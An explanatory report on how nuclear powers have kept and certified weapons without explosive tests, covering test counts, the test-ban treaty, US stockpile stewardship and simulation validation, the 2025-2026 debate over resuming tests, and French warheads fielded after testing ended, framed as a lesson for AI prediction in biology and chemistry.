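# Simulation in place of weapons testing, and what it implies for AI in dangerous fields

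## What does a weapons test show, and what must a simulation supply instead?

In an explosive nuclear test, a nuclear device releases energy from a self-sustaining chain reaction. Eight countries carried out more than 2,000 such tests between 1945 and 2017. Seven of the eight stopped during the 1990s but kept their weapons, and several now rely on computer simulation, inspection and limited experiments to judge whether those weapons would still work. Their experience of working without the decisive experiment bears on the newer question of how far AI systems could replace laboratory and field experiments in biology and chemistry, where some results could also be used to develop weapons.

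### The tests and their purposes

The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests in *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, just over half of them American. About a quarter of the total (528) took place in the atmosphere and the rest underground.

| Country | Tests | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
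| United Kingdom | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |

Totals vary a little with the counting rules. The US government's figure is 1,054 because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* gives a total of 2,058 because it lists three American explosions for 1945 where the Association lists one. The extra two match the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fedchenko and the Association both count each set of simultaneous explosions by India or Pakistan in 1998 as one test.

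The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists four purposes for the tests: to prove that a weapon would work as designed, to advance weapon design, to determine a weapon's effects, and to verify its safety. A Defense Department list, reproduced by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, also includes repair tests, which confirmed a suspected problem in weapons already in service or certified the change meant to correct it.

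Most of the testing effort went into new designs. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) reports that nearly every American weapon system had its own custom warhead, and each new warhead needed at least half a dozen tests. Time's *A History Of U.S. Testing* explained that designers could work out most answers on computers beforehand, but past programmes had produced "embarrassing surprises" and nobody could be sure of a design until it was detonated. Fetter also argues that every nuclear power after the United States held its first test as much to announce a capability as to check a design.

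Tests contributed much less to knowledge about ageing. The fullest public account is *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a chapter from a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded one weapon type from its stockpile each year to build confidence in it. All but two of the warheads were newly made, so these tests showed that the factory had reproduced the design but gave almost no evidence of how twenty years in storage would affect it. The study also found that nobody had ever identified a need to test stockpiled weapons periodically, even when no law or treaty prevented it. Fetter reports only one case in which a nuclear test uncovered a problem in a stockpiled weapon. In the other cases, people already suspected the problem and used a test to assess it.

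The tests were also not a statistical sample. The routine inspection of American warheads shows roughly what such a sample would take. To be 90 per cent confident of noticing any flaw present in at least a tenth of the warheads of one type, staff withdrew 21 or 22 warheads of that type every two years and took them apart. If one warhead in ten has a flaw, a single explosive test would miss it nine times out of ten, while the chance that 22 warheads picked at random are all free of it is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10 per cent.

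A test did give a result for the whole device at once. An explosion includes every physical effect that matters, including any the designers forgot or never knew about, while a calculation includes only what somebody put into it. A test could therefore prove the designers' predictions wrong, and this third function, a check on their judgement, is the hardest to replace.

Fetter distinguishes the reliability of weapons from confidence in them. Reliability is how well the weapons perform, which enough tests could measure. Confidence is what the people responsible for them believe. Without tests, competent staff may lose faith in weapons that are sound, or poor staff may be certain of weapons that would fail. Many designers of the time expected to become less sure of themselves. Fetter suspected that the opposite might happen, because scientists with no data to prove them wrong could grow more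 confident in their theories, particularly if colleagues who preferred experimental proof left the laboratories. He offered this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason to ask who is in a position to contradict any simulation.

The US weapons laboratories argued in those years that they could not keep the weapons reliable without testing. Their main evidence was past problems that tests had helped to correct. Fetter replied that using a test to fix a problem does not prove the test was necessary, and that in many cases testing was merely cheaper or more convenient. The National Academies reached much the same view ten years later, adding that even in the testing era, confidence in a weapon's nuclear parts had ultimately depended on the informed judgement of a competent staff.

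### The parts of a simulation

A simulation code is a computer program that calculates how a physical system behaves from equations, measured data and adjusted parameters. The equations describe how quantities such as speed, pressure and temperature affect one another, and the measured data describe the materials and starting conditions. Parameters are numbers that represent what the equations do not derive from first principles, and modellers set them by comparing results with observations. Computing power limits how finely the program can divide space and time, and how many cases it can run. People choose the equations, decide what to leave out and judge whether the output is believable.

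Four terms help explain when trust in a simulation is justified. Calibration means adjusting a simulation's parameters until its results match past measurements. Code verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which concerns only mathematics and programming. (In arms control, "verification" means checking whether states keep an agreement, which is more clearly called treaty monitoring.) Validation means checking the simulation's predictions against measurements that were not used to calibrate it. Extrapolation means using the simulation under conditions outside those in which it has been checked.

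Agreement with the results used to calibrate a model is weak evidence that the model is right, because a modeller with enough adjustable parameters can make even a poor model fit almost any set of old results. Validation checks the model against measurements the modeller had not used, and a correct prediction of one is much stronger evidence. Explosive tests provided such measurements, but they were very expensive.

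Weapon designers used simulations long before testing stopped. Practical limits had always kept them from testing a design under every condition in the military requirements, so, as the National Academies describe, they used codes and often primitive computers to interpolate between test results and extrapolate beyond them. When testing ended, they still had the codes but could get no new full-scale results to check them against. Stockpile stewardship, the US programme that maintains nuclear weapons without explosive tests, developed in response.

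An experiment can also be a stand-in for the real situation. Before the moratorium, the United States used some underground explosions to find out how well its equipment would withstand radiation from an enemy weapon. Laboratory machines, combined with computer models, had already begun to replace those tests while they were still legal, partly because of cost and partly because, for some effects, they came closer to the expected threat than an underground explosion did. It is therefore more useful to compare each method with the situation people care about than to assume that a full-scale test matches it best.

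An ordinary engineering job from August 2026 uses the same method. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a prototype transport truck, loaded with mock weapons, into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash in the programme, and the engineers will use the data to simulate many other kinds of crash. Two tests therefore have to support predictions about crashes that nobody will stage, and the value of those predictions depends on how closely those crashes resemble the staged ones.

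### A worked example: braking distance

A model small enough to check by hand shows where such predictions go wrong. A car with its brakes fully on loses its energy of motion to friction with the road. Setting the two equal gives ½mv² = μmgd, where m is the car's mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), d the distance it takes to stop, and μ a number for the grip between tyre and road. The mass cancels, which leaves

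d = v²/(2μg)

The equation does not give the value of μ. Suppose an engineer calibrates the model by measuring some stops on dry roads at low speed and finding that μ = 0.8 fits them best. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the model then gives a stopping distance of about 12 metres.

Code verification would catch a different kind of mistake. If the programmer forgot to convert kilometres per hour into metres per second, the program would print 159 metres for the same stop, and the engineer could spot the arithmetic error without measuring tyres or roads. For validation, the engineer could predict the length of a stop from 40 km/h, about 8 metres, and then measure a real one that was not used to choose μ. If the prediction holds, the model now has a correct program, a good fit and a successful independent check.

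The engineer next applies the model to a motorway, where it gives 83 metres at 130 km/h. This is an extrapolation, since all the measurements come from low speeds, but suppose it is right for a dry road. On a wet road μ might be 0.4, half the dry value. Distance varies inversely with μ, so the car would need about 166 metres. A driver who trusted the 83-metre figure and braked at once for an obstacle 100 metres ahead would still hit it at roughly 80 km/h.

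The equation holds on the wet road as well as on the dry one, and the program solved it correctly each time. The answer for the wet road was wrong because every measurement behind μ = 0.8 came from dry roads. A faster computer would have produced the same wrong answer, and another thousand dry stops would only have made the engineer more confident in it. A few stops in the rain would have exposed the problem, as would a colleague asking about the weather.

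Weapon scientists face the same difficulty with far more parameters, and they cannot run a new test to check their predictions. The National Academies expected that replacement parts for old warheads would never match the originals exactly, because materials and manufacturing processes change. They advised keeping any change well inside the range that past tests had explored. The study leaves the decision about where that range ends to expert judgement.

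### The 1996 treaty and its status

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Under Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each member state promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, to prevent such explosions in territory under its control, and not to encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The article sets no minimum size. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes the standard as "zero-yield", meaning that it bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, which use weapon materials but never reach such a reaction. It also permits computer simulation, though some governments disputed this limit on its scope during the negotiations.

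The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Support elsewhere is close to universal. When Tonga ratified in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to its own organisation, the CTBTO (*Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026).

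The United States therefore refrains from testing mostly as a matter of policy. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A 1992 law barred US tests after September 1996, but only until another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have since done so. Successive presidents have kept a voluntary moratorium. The National Academies also interpret the US signature on the treaty as precluding tests unless the president formally announces that the country does not intend to ratify it.

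That restraint is under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. The United States has also accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both governments deny. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. Even so, countries have declared fewer than a dozen tests in thirty years.

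### Why consult the nuclear record

In silico work is done by computation, without handling any material. A wet lab is a laboratory where people or machines handle real biological or chemical material. Uplift is how much AI improves what a person or group can do.

People worry about AI in biology and chemistry partly because computational work could help someone cause harm. If a model could reliably predict the results of experiments, a person with harmful aims might need to run fewer of them, and so need less skill, less time in a wet lab and less contact with suppliers and colleagues who might notice something wrong. A researcher developing a vaccine would benefit from the same predictions. How much either of them benefits depends on whether the predictions hold for cases that nobody has measured.

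Nuclear weapons are one field where governments have had to answer that question, with large budgets and serious consequences for a mistake. Governments have also tried to stop others from acquiring the computers, codes and test data that make such predictions possible, so the record covers efforts to control the capability as well as to build it. Its main limitation as a guide to other fields is that American modellers started with measurements from more than a thousand explosions. Many of the later results are directly relevant to the designs they now look after, though the tested devices were seldom exact copies of the production warheads. Branches of biology and chemistry differ enormously in how much comparable data they have.

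## How has the United States kept its nuclear arsenal without explosive tests?

In September 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which imposed an end to nuclear testing that the weapons laboratories had not asked for. President George H. W. Bush signed it days after the last American test. The amendment paused testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more tests before a cut-off in September 1996. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, and none of the 15 tests took place.

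### From moratorium to programme

After Clinton's decision, the government had no agreed way to vouch for the weapons it intended to keep. The Congressional Research Service describes two presidential directives from 1993 that addressed this problem. One, whose text is still unpublished, reportedly continued the moratorium and required the Energy Department to protect its ability to resume testing. The other set the policy of maintaining the stockpile without tests, under either the moratorium or a future treaty.

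Victor Reis, who took charge of the department's weapons programmes that year, proposed a plan to gather in pieces the evidence that a test had provided all at once. Laboratory experiments would measure how materials and components behave, closer inspection would show how the weapons were changing, and much faster computers would combine the results into a prediction for the whole weapon. Designers had long used computer codes to decide what to test, and would now use them to reach the final judgement. The plan also promised the laboratories large new machines and decades of research. This helped win over scientists who had opposed a test ban, though some disarmament groups called it a payoff.

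In 1995, when treaty negotiators were deciding how small an explosion to ban, it was still unclear whether the plan could work. The government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence. The panel included several veteran weapon designers. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded in *Nuclear Testing* that the country could have "high confidence" in the weapons it planned to keep. They based this on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 tests of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. Those 150 are more relevant than the older tests, since scientists can learn little from a 1950s test about a warhead designed in the 1970s.

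The panel also reviewed the laboratories' main evidence for testing, which was the past faults that tests had helped to resolve. It found that most of these faults came from incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers at the time knew less and had weaker computers. It was persuaded that the laboratories had since corrected them. An old design that had already gone through this process was therefore safer to keep without testing than a new one would be.

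Some people wanted the treaty to allow small nuclear explosions, well under a thousand tons of TNT equivalent, as a check on rebuilt weapons. Drell and colleagues accepted that such tests could add some confidence, but only if they continued indefinitely. The changes that most need checking are those introduced when a factory remakes a part decades later, so a few years of small tests in the 1990s could not have covered them. Allowing small tests permanently would have turned the ban into a limit on the size of explosions. Drell and colleagues ranked these tests below good stewardship and below simple measures to give the existing weapons more room for error. They considered the smallest nuclear tests of limited value to the United States at any time.

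The panel's endorsement depended on steady government funding for inspection, research and a working industrial base. Laboratory managers also had to reward work that had lost some of its glamour, and engineers had to resist "improvements" that might make a weapon less reliable. The panel explicitly assumed that the United States would keep a credible deterrent, continue to support non-proliferation, and keep to its policy of developing no new weapon designs. It also wanted the country to be ready to invoke the treaty's withdrawal clause if a fault destroyed confidence in a weapon type, because a full test might be the only way to certify the repair.

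A week after the report's release, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He attached similar conditions, including that the stockpile be certified every year and that the United States be ready to withdraw from the treaty if certification failed.

### The yearly cycle

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, now runs the programme. Three laboratories do most of the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore look after the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia looks after most of the other parts.

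The cycle starts with routine inspections of the weapons, in which staff look for cracks, corrosion and other changes in the components. They can fire, heat, shake or switch on many non-nuclear parts just as would happen in use, and military crews fly weapons with mock nuclear parts. Most of a weapon's components are non-nuclear, so ordinary engineering tests still cover a large share of it. When staff find something unexpected, the laboratories open a formal investigation to decide whether it affects safety or performance.

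Inspectors can tell that a material has changed, but often not what difference the change would make. Experiments supply part of that answer. Scientists carried out 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and NNSA officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade. At Livermore, the National Ignition Facility uses lasers to produce extreme temperatures and pressures in a tiny target. It achieved fusion ignition in 2022, ten years later than its planners had expected from simulations. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, told a House subcommittee in his *Testimony Statement* (2026) that a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. The output was roughly the energy in two kilograms of TNT, which shows how much smaller laboratory experiments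 are than the explosion of a whole weapon.

Without new explosive tests, analysts have to use simulation to judge whether a weapon would still work. They first use a computer code to simulate old explosive tests and compare its output with the measurements recorded at the time. If the code reproduces those measurements well enough, they use it to simulate the weapon in its current condition, including the changes that inspectors have found and the material properties that experimenters have measured. They repeat the calculation many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the result varies.

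Laboratories use the records of old explosive tests both to calibrate their codes and to validate them, and the number of records is fixed. A laboratory can set aside some tests and check whether a code predicts them, but the people who write the code usually know how those tests turned out. Each new generation of codes is also checked against the same results. Agreement with them therefore becomes weaker evidence over time, and new experiments matter more, even though each one covers only part of the problem.

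Review by a rival is the main safeguard against shared mistakes. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed since the 1950s. Each has its own designers and codes, and its teams check the other's conclusions for errors. If the two laboratories' codes disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is less conclusive because both laboratories learned from the same tests and could have left out the same effect.

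At the end of each year, the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who would be in charge of using the weapons, sign letters assessing the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type. Under a 2002 law, each must also say whether an explosive test is needed to resolve any problem. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments but must pass the letters on to the president unchanged, and the president sends them to Congress. This holds named people accountable for the judgement and makes it harder for a political superior to soften bad news. If an urgent problem appeared between assessments, the two secretaries, the president and Congress would hear of it separately.

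Every assessment so far has concluded that no test is needed. In August 2024 the NNSA's administrator said there were "no technical reasons" for one. A former chief scientist of the agency goes further in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, arguing that the country understands its weapons better now than when it was testing them. The old tests used specially instrumented devices, their designers usually set them up to succeed, and a success revealed little about how close the device had come to failing. Simulations can explore failures that nobody would have used a test to study. These are good reasons to think that understanding has improved, but they come from someone who helped run the programme, and the three decades of favourable assessments are a record of expert opinion.

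### Faster computers and their price

Reis's plan called for computers that did not yet exist. In 1995 the Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to have them built, with a target of 100 trillion calculations per second by 2004. Livermore passed that speed in 2005. The table lists selected machines and their speeds on the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers.

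| Year | Machine | Laboratory | Trillion calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | ASCI Red | Sandia | 1 |
| 2005 | BlueGene/L | Livermore | 281 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 1,026 |
| 2012 | Sequoia | Livermore | 16,325 |
| 2018 | Sierra | Livermore | 94,640 |
| 2025 | El Capitan | Livermore | 1,809,000 |

El Capitan, which ranked as the world's fastest computer in 2025, is about 1.7 million times as fast as ASCI Red, but the gain in detail is much smaller. A three-dimensional simulation divides space into small cells. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. If scientists used all the extra speed for detail, the cells would be about 36 times narrower than on ASCI Red, because 36⁴ is about 1.7 million. In practice, they use much of it for more complete equations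 and for repeated runs that show how uncertain an answer is.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the estimated cost of the initiative's first five years had risen from $1.7 billion in 1995 to $2.9 billion. Some of the increase came from the shift towards simulation and some from poor estimating. The managers had an outdated strategic plan and hundreds of loosely defined milestones, and the auditors could not tell which milestones the managers had met, missed or abandoned. GAO also warned that, besides hardware, a "virtual test" would require the laboratories to bring data from physics experiments into the codes and to recruit and keep people with rare skills.

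The NNSA's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year has a similar balance. According to Williams, the agency is asking for $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for the programme that runs subcritical and other experiments. The two experimental programmes together would get more than two and a half times as much as computing. A country that replaces explosive tests with simulation still needs a great deal of laboratory work every year.

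### Margin and uncertainty

An annual assessment has to turn all this evidence into a decision. In the early 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore settled on a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin (M) is how far expected performance exceeds the requirement, and the uncertainty (U) is how wrong that estimate might be. If M divided by U is greater than 1, expected performance exceeds the requirement by more than the possible error.

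A hypothetical bridge cable shows how this works. Engineers need the cable to hold 100 tonnes and expect it to hold 120, so the margin is 20 tonnes. When the cable is new, they think their estimate could be wrong by 10 tonnes either way. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is 20/10 = 2, and even in the worst case the cable holds 110 tonnes. Thirty years later, nobody has seen the cable weaken, and the best estimate is still 120 tonnes. But the engineers are no longer sure what rust has done inside it, so they put the uncertainty at 25 tonnes. The ratio falls to 20/25 = 0.8, and the cable might hold only 95 tonnes, 5 fewer than it needs to.

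| Cable | Expected strength | Requirement | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 120 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Aged | 120 | 100 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Aged, after a close inspection | 120 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Aged, after reinforcement | 135 | 100 | 35 | 25 | 1.4 |

The last two rows show the two kinds of remedy. Inspection, experiments and better simulation reduce the uncertainty. Reinforcement increases the margin, and it helps even if the engineers never find out exactly what the rust has done. This is why JASON in 1995 strongly emphasized giving each weapon type more margin during ordinary maintenance. The measures it had in mind were straightforward and protected against errors that no one had yet identified.

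Published margins are not always comparable, because people define "margin" differently. Drell and colleagues measured it from the minimum expected performance, which gives the new cable a margin of 10 tonnes (110 minus 100) and the aged one a margin of minus 5. They had already subtracted the uncertainty, so dividing their figure by the uncertainty would count it twice.

The uncertainty also needs a definition, because two teams could report the same ratio and mean different things by it. If 10 tonnes is an absolute limit on the error, a ratio of 2 means that the new cable cannot fail under its required load. If 10 tonnes is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped spread of possible errors, a ratio of 2 leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the cable is too weak, and a ratio of 0.8 leaves about a 21 per cent chance.

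A more serious weakness is that people estimate U, and they can include only the doubts they have thought of. An engineer who never considered rust would still set U at 10 tonnes after thirty years and report a ratio of 2. A crew could settle the matter by loading a spare cable until it broke, but without explosive tests, weapon scientists rely on inspectors, experimenters and the rival laboratory to notice what they have overlooked.

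### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Defense Department to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, beginning immediately. *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), by the Deep Cuts commission of arms control specialists, notes that President Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of two new Russian delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater vehicle. Neither was a test of a nuclear explosive.

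Trump's order was unclear. The Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, as Lewis and Stein pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), an episode of their arms control podcast. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the plan was for "systems tests" without a nuclear explosion, Defense Daily reported in *Trump*. The United States was already doing such tests. The timing was also odd because the annual certification of the stockpile had come only a few weeks earlier, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) observed.

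Officials kept the option of explosive testing open through 2026. In January Williams said that the decision belonged to the president and that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with him about it (Salem, 2026, *NNSA's Williams*). In February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China in a speech of conducting a secret test in June 2020, and Williams repeated the accusation to Congress in April. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data from the day of the alleged test as inconclusive. In *Vasquez Presses Administration Officials on Their Openness to Resuming Above-Ground Nuclear Testing* (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, 2026), a New Mexico congressman claimed that the administration was even open to above-ground tests, which a treaty has barred the United States from conducting since 1963.

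In May, Wright said that the country had no need to resume explosive testing, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could choose to do so for other reasons, as Salem reported in *Wright* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on readiness for an explosive test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Steven Horsford, whose state of Nevada would almost certainly host a test, proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would allow one only if another country tested first or a technical need arose, and only after 180 days' notice to Congress.

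On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. It concerned the muffled kind of explosion that Washington accuses China of conducting, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026), which also quotes China calling the accusation "entirely unfounded". A week earlier, Russia's foreign ministry had called Trump's order a direct threat to the worldwide moratorium and said that Russia still observed its own, according to Russian state media (RT, *Захарова*, 2026). As of early December 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing.

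The United States could not resume explosive nuclear testing immediately. *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, judges that even a few months would probably be too short. Official policy calls for a test within 36 months of a decision, using a weapon from the stockpile and limited instruments. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies finding that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than technical preparation does. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

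The time needed to carry out a test also depends on its purpose. The Energy Department told Congress in 2011 that a very simple test for political purposes might take as little as six to ten months, a fully instrumented one to study a complex stockpile problem 24 to 36 months, and one to develop a new capability up to 60 months. The quickest test would mostly show that the United States was willing to carry one out, so the laboratories would have to wait years for a test that could help them learn about their simulations.

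### Arguments for and against resuming

Supporters of testing can point out that no explosion has checked the annual assessments since 1992, while parts have aged and factories have remade some of them. JASON accepted that such changes might add up over the long term and reduce confidence. Exploding one weapon from the stockpile would test the codes against a real result, and a failure would be extremely important to know about. In November 2026 the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey gave another reason for testing, according to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall. He wants to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear explosion, which is a question about a weapon's effects rather than about the stockpile.

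Some arguments for testing are political. Officials in Trump's first term discussed a test as a way to pressure Russia and China in arms talks. Others think it is unfair, and eventually dangerous, for the United States to observe a strict ban while its rivals secretly learn from small explosions.

That last argument depends on how much weapons laboratories can learn from small explosions. JASON found in 1995 that the smallest ones would be of little use to the United States because they reveal too little about how a complete weapon performs. If China and Russia have carried out the very small tests that Washington alleges, matching them "on an equal basis" would give the laboratories little that they need. The laboratories would learn more from a larger test, but it would still provide only one data point.

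Opponents of testing add that rivals would learn more from new tests than the United States would. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that Russia and China are at a disadvantage because the United States has more test data and much better computing, and that an American test would free them to catch up. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (Defense News, 2025) took the same view, as did Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada in the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. Putin has promised to respond in kind to any country that tests. The argument is strongest for China, which has done few tests, and weaker for Russia, which has data from hundreds. It also lends some support to the case for testing. If new tests would help China so much, then explosive tests still provide knowledge that simulation does not, and the American advantage lies in having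 collected so much of it before 1992.

For the weapons now in the stockpile, the case against resuming tests is stronger. The people who sign the assessments have not asked for a test, the energy secretary sees no need for one, and rivals would probably gain a lot if testing resumed. Suspicion about secret tests can also be addressed without resuming tests. The Arms Control Association proposes that the nuclear powers agree on technical measures at their test sites to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. The remaining case for testing is mainly political, and better simulation codes would not resolve it.

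The technical case for explosive testing would be stronger for a weapon that differs from the designs already tested. JASON's confidence was based on the assumption that the United States would develop no such weapons. In April 2026 Williams told Congress that the NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and that its laboratories were working on novel weapons.

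## Can a new weapon be fielded without a full test?

Countries have built crude nuclear weapons without a full test. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was the first of its type to be exploded, and South Africa later built six weapons without an explosive test. Modern warheads are harder to trust without a test because their designers sought much higher performance at much lower weight and left less room for error.

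### Keeping, changing and designing

Old test results are more useful the closer a weapon is to a design that was tested. When a laboratory keeps a tested design and replaces worn parts with the closest copies the factory can make, the old results apply almost directly. When it changes a design modestly, perhaps to suit a different missile, most of the tested device stays the same, and scientists have to show that the altered part does not upset the rest. A new design combines parts or principles in a way that no explosive test has covered. Scientists can still use old tests to check their simulation codes, but those tests cannot show that the new device works.

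Since 1992, the United States has fielded at least one modestly changed warhead without an explosive test. The W76-2, which it began producing in 2019, is a less powerful version of a warhead that its submarines already carried.

Governments have reasons to call their work modest, so how much of a warhead had already been through an explosive test is more informative than whether its government calls the weapon new. For example, François Geleznikoff, then head of France's weapons programme, told a parliamentary hearing that if future defences force France to adapt a missile and its warhead, the result is not a new type of weapon, only one that has kept its ability to do its job (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2018).

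### France's last tests

France has given the clearest public account of fielding new warheads after a test ban. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs and guarantees the warheads. According to the CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), staff began preparing in 1991 for a limit on testing, and President François Mitterrand suspended French tests the next year.

The TN 75, a submarine warhead still in service in 2023, had taken 26 explosive tests to develop and guarantee. Vincenzo Salvetti, Geleznikoff's successor, told deputies that the tests had let designers work close to the limits below which a weapon fails, and that nothing else could have produced such a highly optimised device (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2023). Such a warhead suits a country that can keep testing. Once testing stops, a small calculation error could put a remade or altered version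 below those limits.

The CEA responded by developing "robust" designs, which stayed further from the limits and were less sensitive to manufacturing variations and to physical effects that the models of the day represented poorly. The designers had listed the weaknesses of their simulations and then chosen devices for which those weaknesses mattered less. They accepted a less optimised weapon in return for a larger margin because they could not count on reducing the uncertainty.

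They also wanted to explode the robust designs before the ban. In 1994 Mitterrand had called for a complete simulation that would let France develop the weapons it would need around 2010 with no new tests. During the moratorium he still let the laboratory prepare one test a year, up to building the container that would hold the device. His successor, Jacques Chirac, approved a final series in the Pacific, which ran from September 1995 to January 1996 amid international protests. France carried out six of the eight tests it had planned, according to the CEA's *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), and then dismantled the test site.

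Two new warheads followed, one for aircraft in 2009 and one for submarines in 2016 (CEA, 2018). Neither had an explosive test of its own. The CEA guaranteed them with three successive generations of codes, laboratory experiments and, by 2010, about 20,000 times the computing power it had in 1996. The programme cost about €7 billion over 20 years. Geleznikoff told deputies that simulation had made guaranteeing the weapons 60 per cent cheaper than in the testing era, but his estimate dates from 2000, before either warhead entered service and before the two largest experimental facilities opened in 2014.

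The laboratory's last check on each generation of codes is to simulate past explosions and compare the output with the records. Salvetti said this made his staff certain of the codes' quality. That is too strong, because the people writing the codes already know how the old tests came out. The CEA is more careful in its own history, where it explains that each laboratory experiment validates only part of the model and that only data from the old explosions can check all of it at once. It calls those data irreplaceable.

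France therefore fielded warheads it had never exploded, but they were based on a kind of device it had tested. Salvetti called the last test series indispensable, though he speaks for the organisation that asked for it. Since Chirac went ahead with the tests, nobody can say whether Mitterrand's plan would have worked. The public record also leaves out how much the finished warheads differ from the devices of 1995–1996, which an outsider would most need to know to judge how much France had to rely on simulation.

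Future warheads may differ more from the designs that were tested. A 2008 French defence white paper said the simulation programme was for adapting weapons, not for developing new weapon systems. In 2018 Geleznikoff said that France could design and guarantee an airborne warhead for any of the missiles under consideration, including very fast and stealthy ones. The replacement for the current airborne missile is due around 2035, almost four decades after the last French test.

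### American and British replacements

The United States considered a similar exchange in the 2000s with the Reliable Replacement Warhead. It was meant to replace highly optimised Cold War warheads, without a test, with ones that had more margin and were easier to manufacture. In 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's proposal over Los Alamos's, largely because Livermore's was closer to devices the laboratory had already tested. JASON reviewed the plan that year and concluded that certification without a test was not yet assured. Congress then refused to fund the project, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009.

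The French had tested their robust designs before they stopped testing. The Americans would have introduced theirs at least fifteen years after their last test, relying only on the designs' resemblance to older devices. Congress stopped the project before anyone could find out whether that resemblance would have been enough.

The NNSA says the main nuclear parts of its current submarine warhead project, the W93, will draw on designs that are already deployed or previously tested, and that the warhead will need no explosive test. Britain announced its own replacement warhead, which it calls Astraea, in 2020. The two countries are developing their warheads in parallel and will share an American-designed outer shell, but Britain describes Astraea as a sovereign design. It has said much less than the NNSA about which tested devices Astraea will resemble.

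| Warhead | Link to tested devices, as far as public | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W76-2 (US) | Version of a warhead already in service | Deployed |
| French airborne warhead | Robust designs exploded in 1995–1996 | In service from 2009 |
| French submarine warhead | Robust designs exploded in 1995–1996 | In service from 2016 |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead (US) | Resemblance to older test devices | Cancelled in 2009 |
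| W93 (US) | Deployed or previously tested designs | In development |
| Astraea (UK) | Few details | In development |

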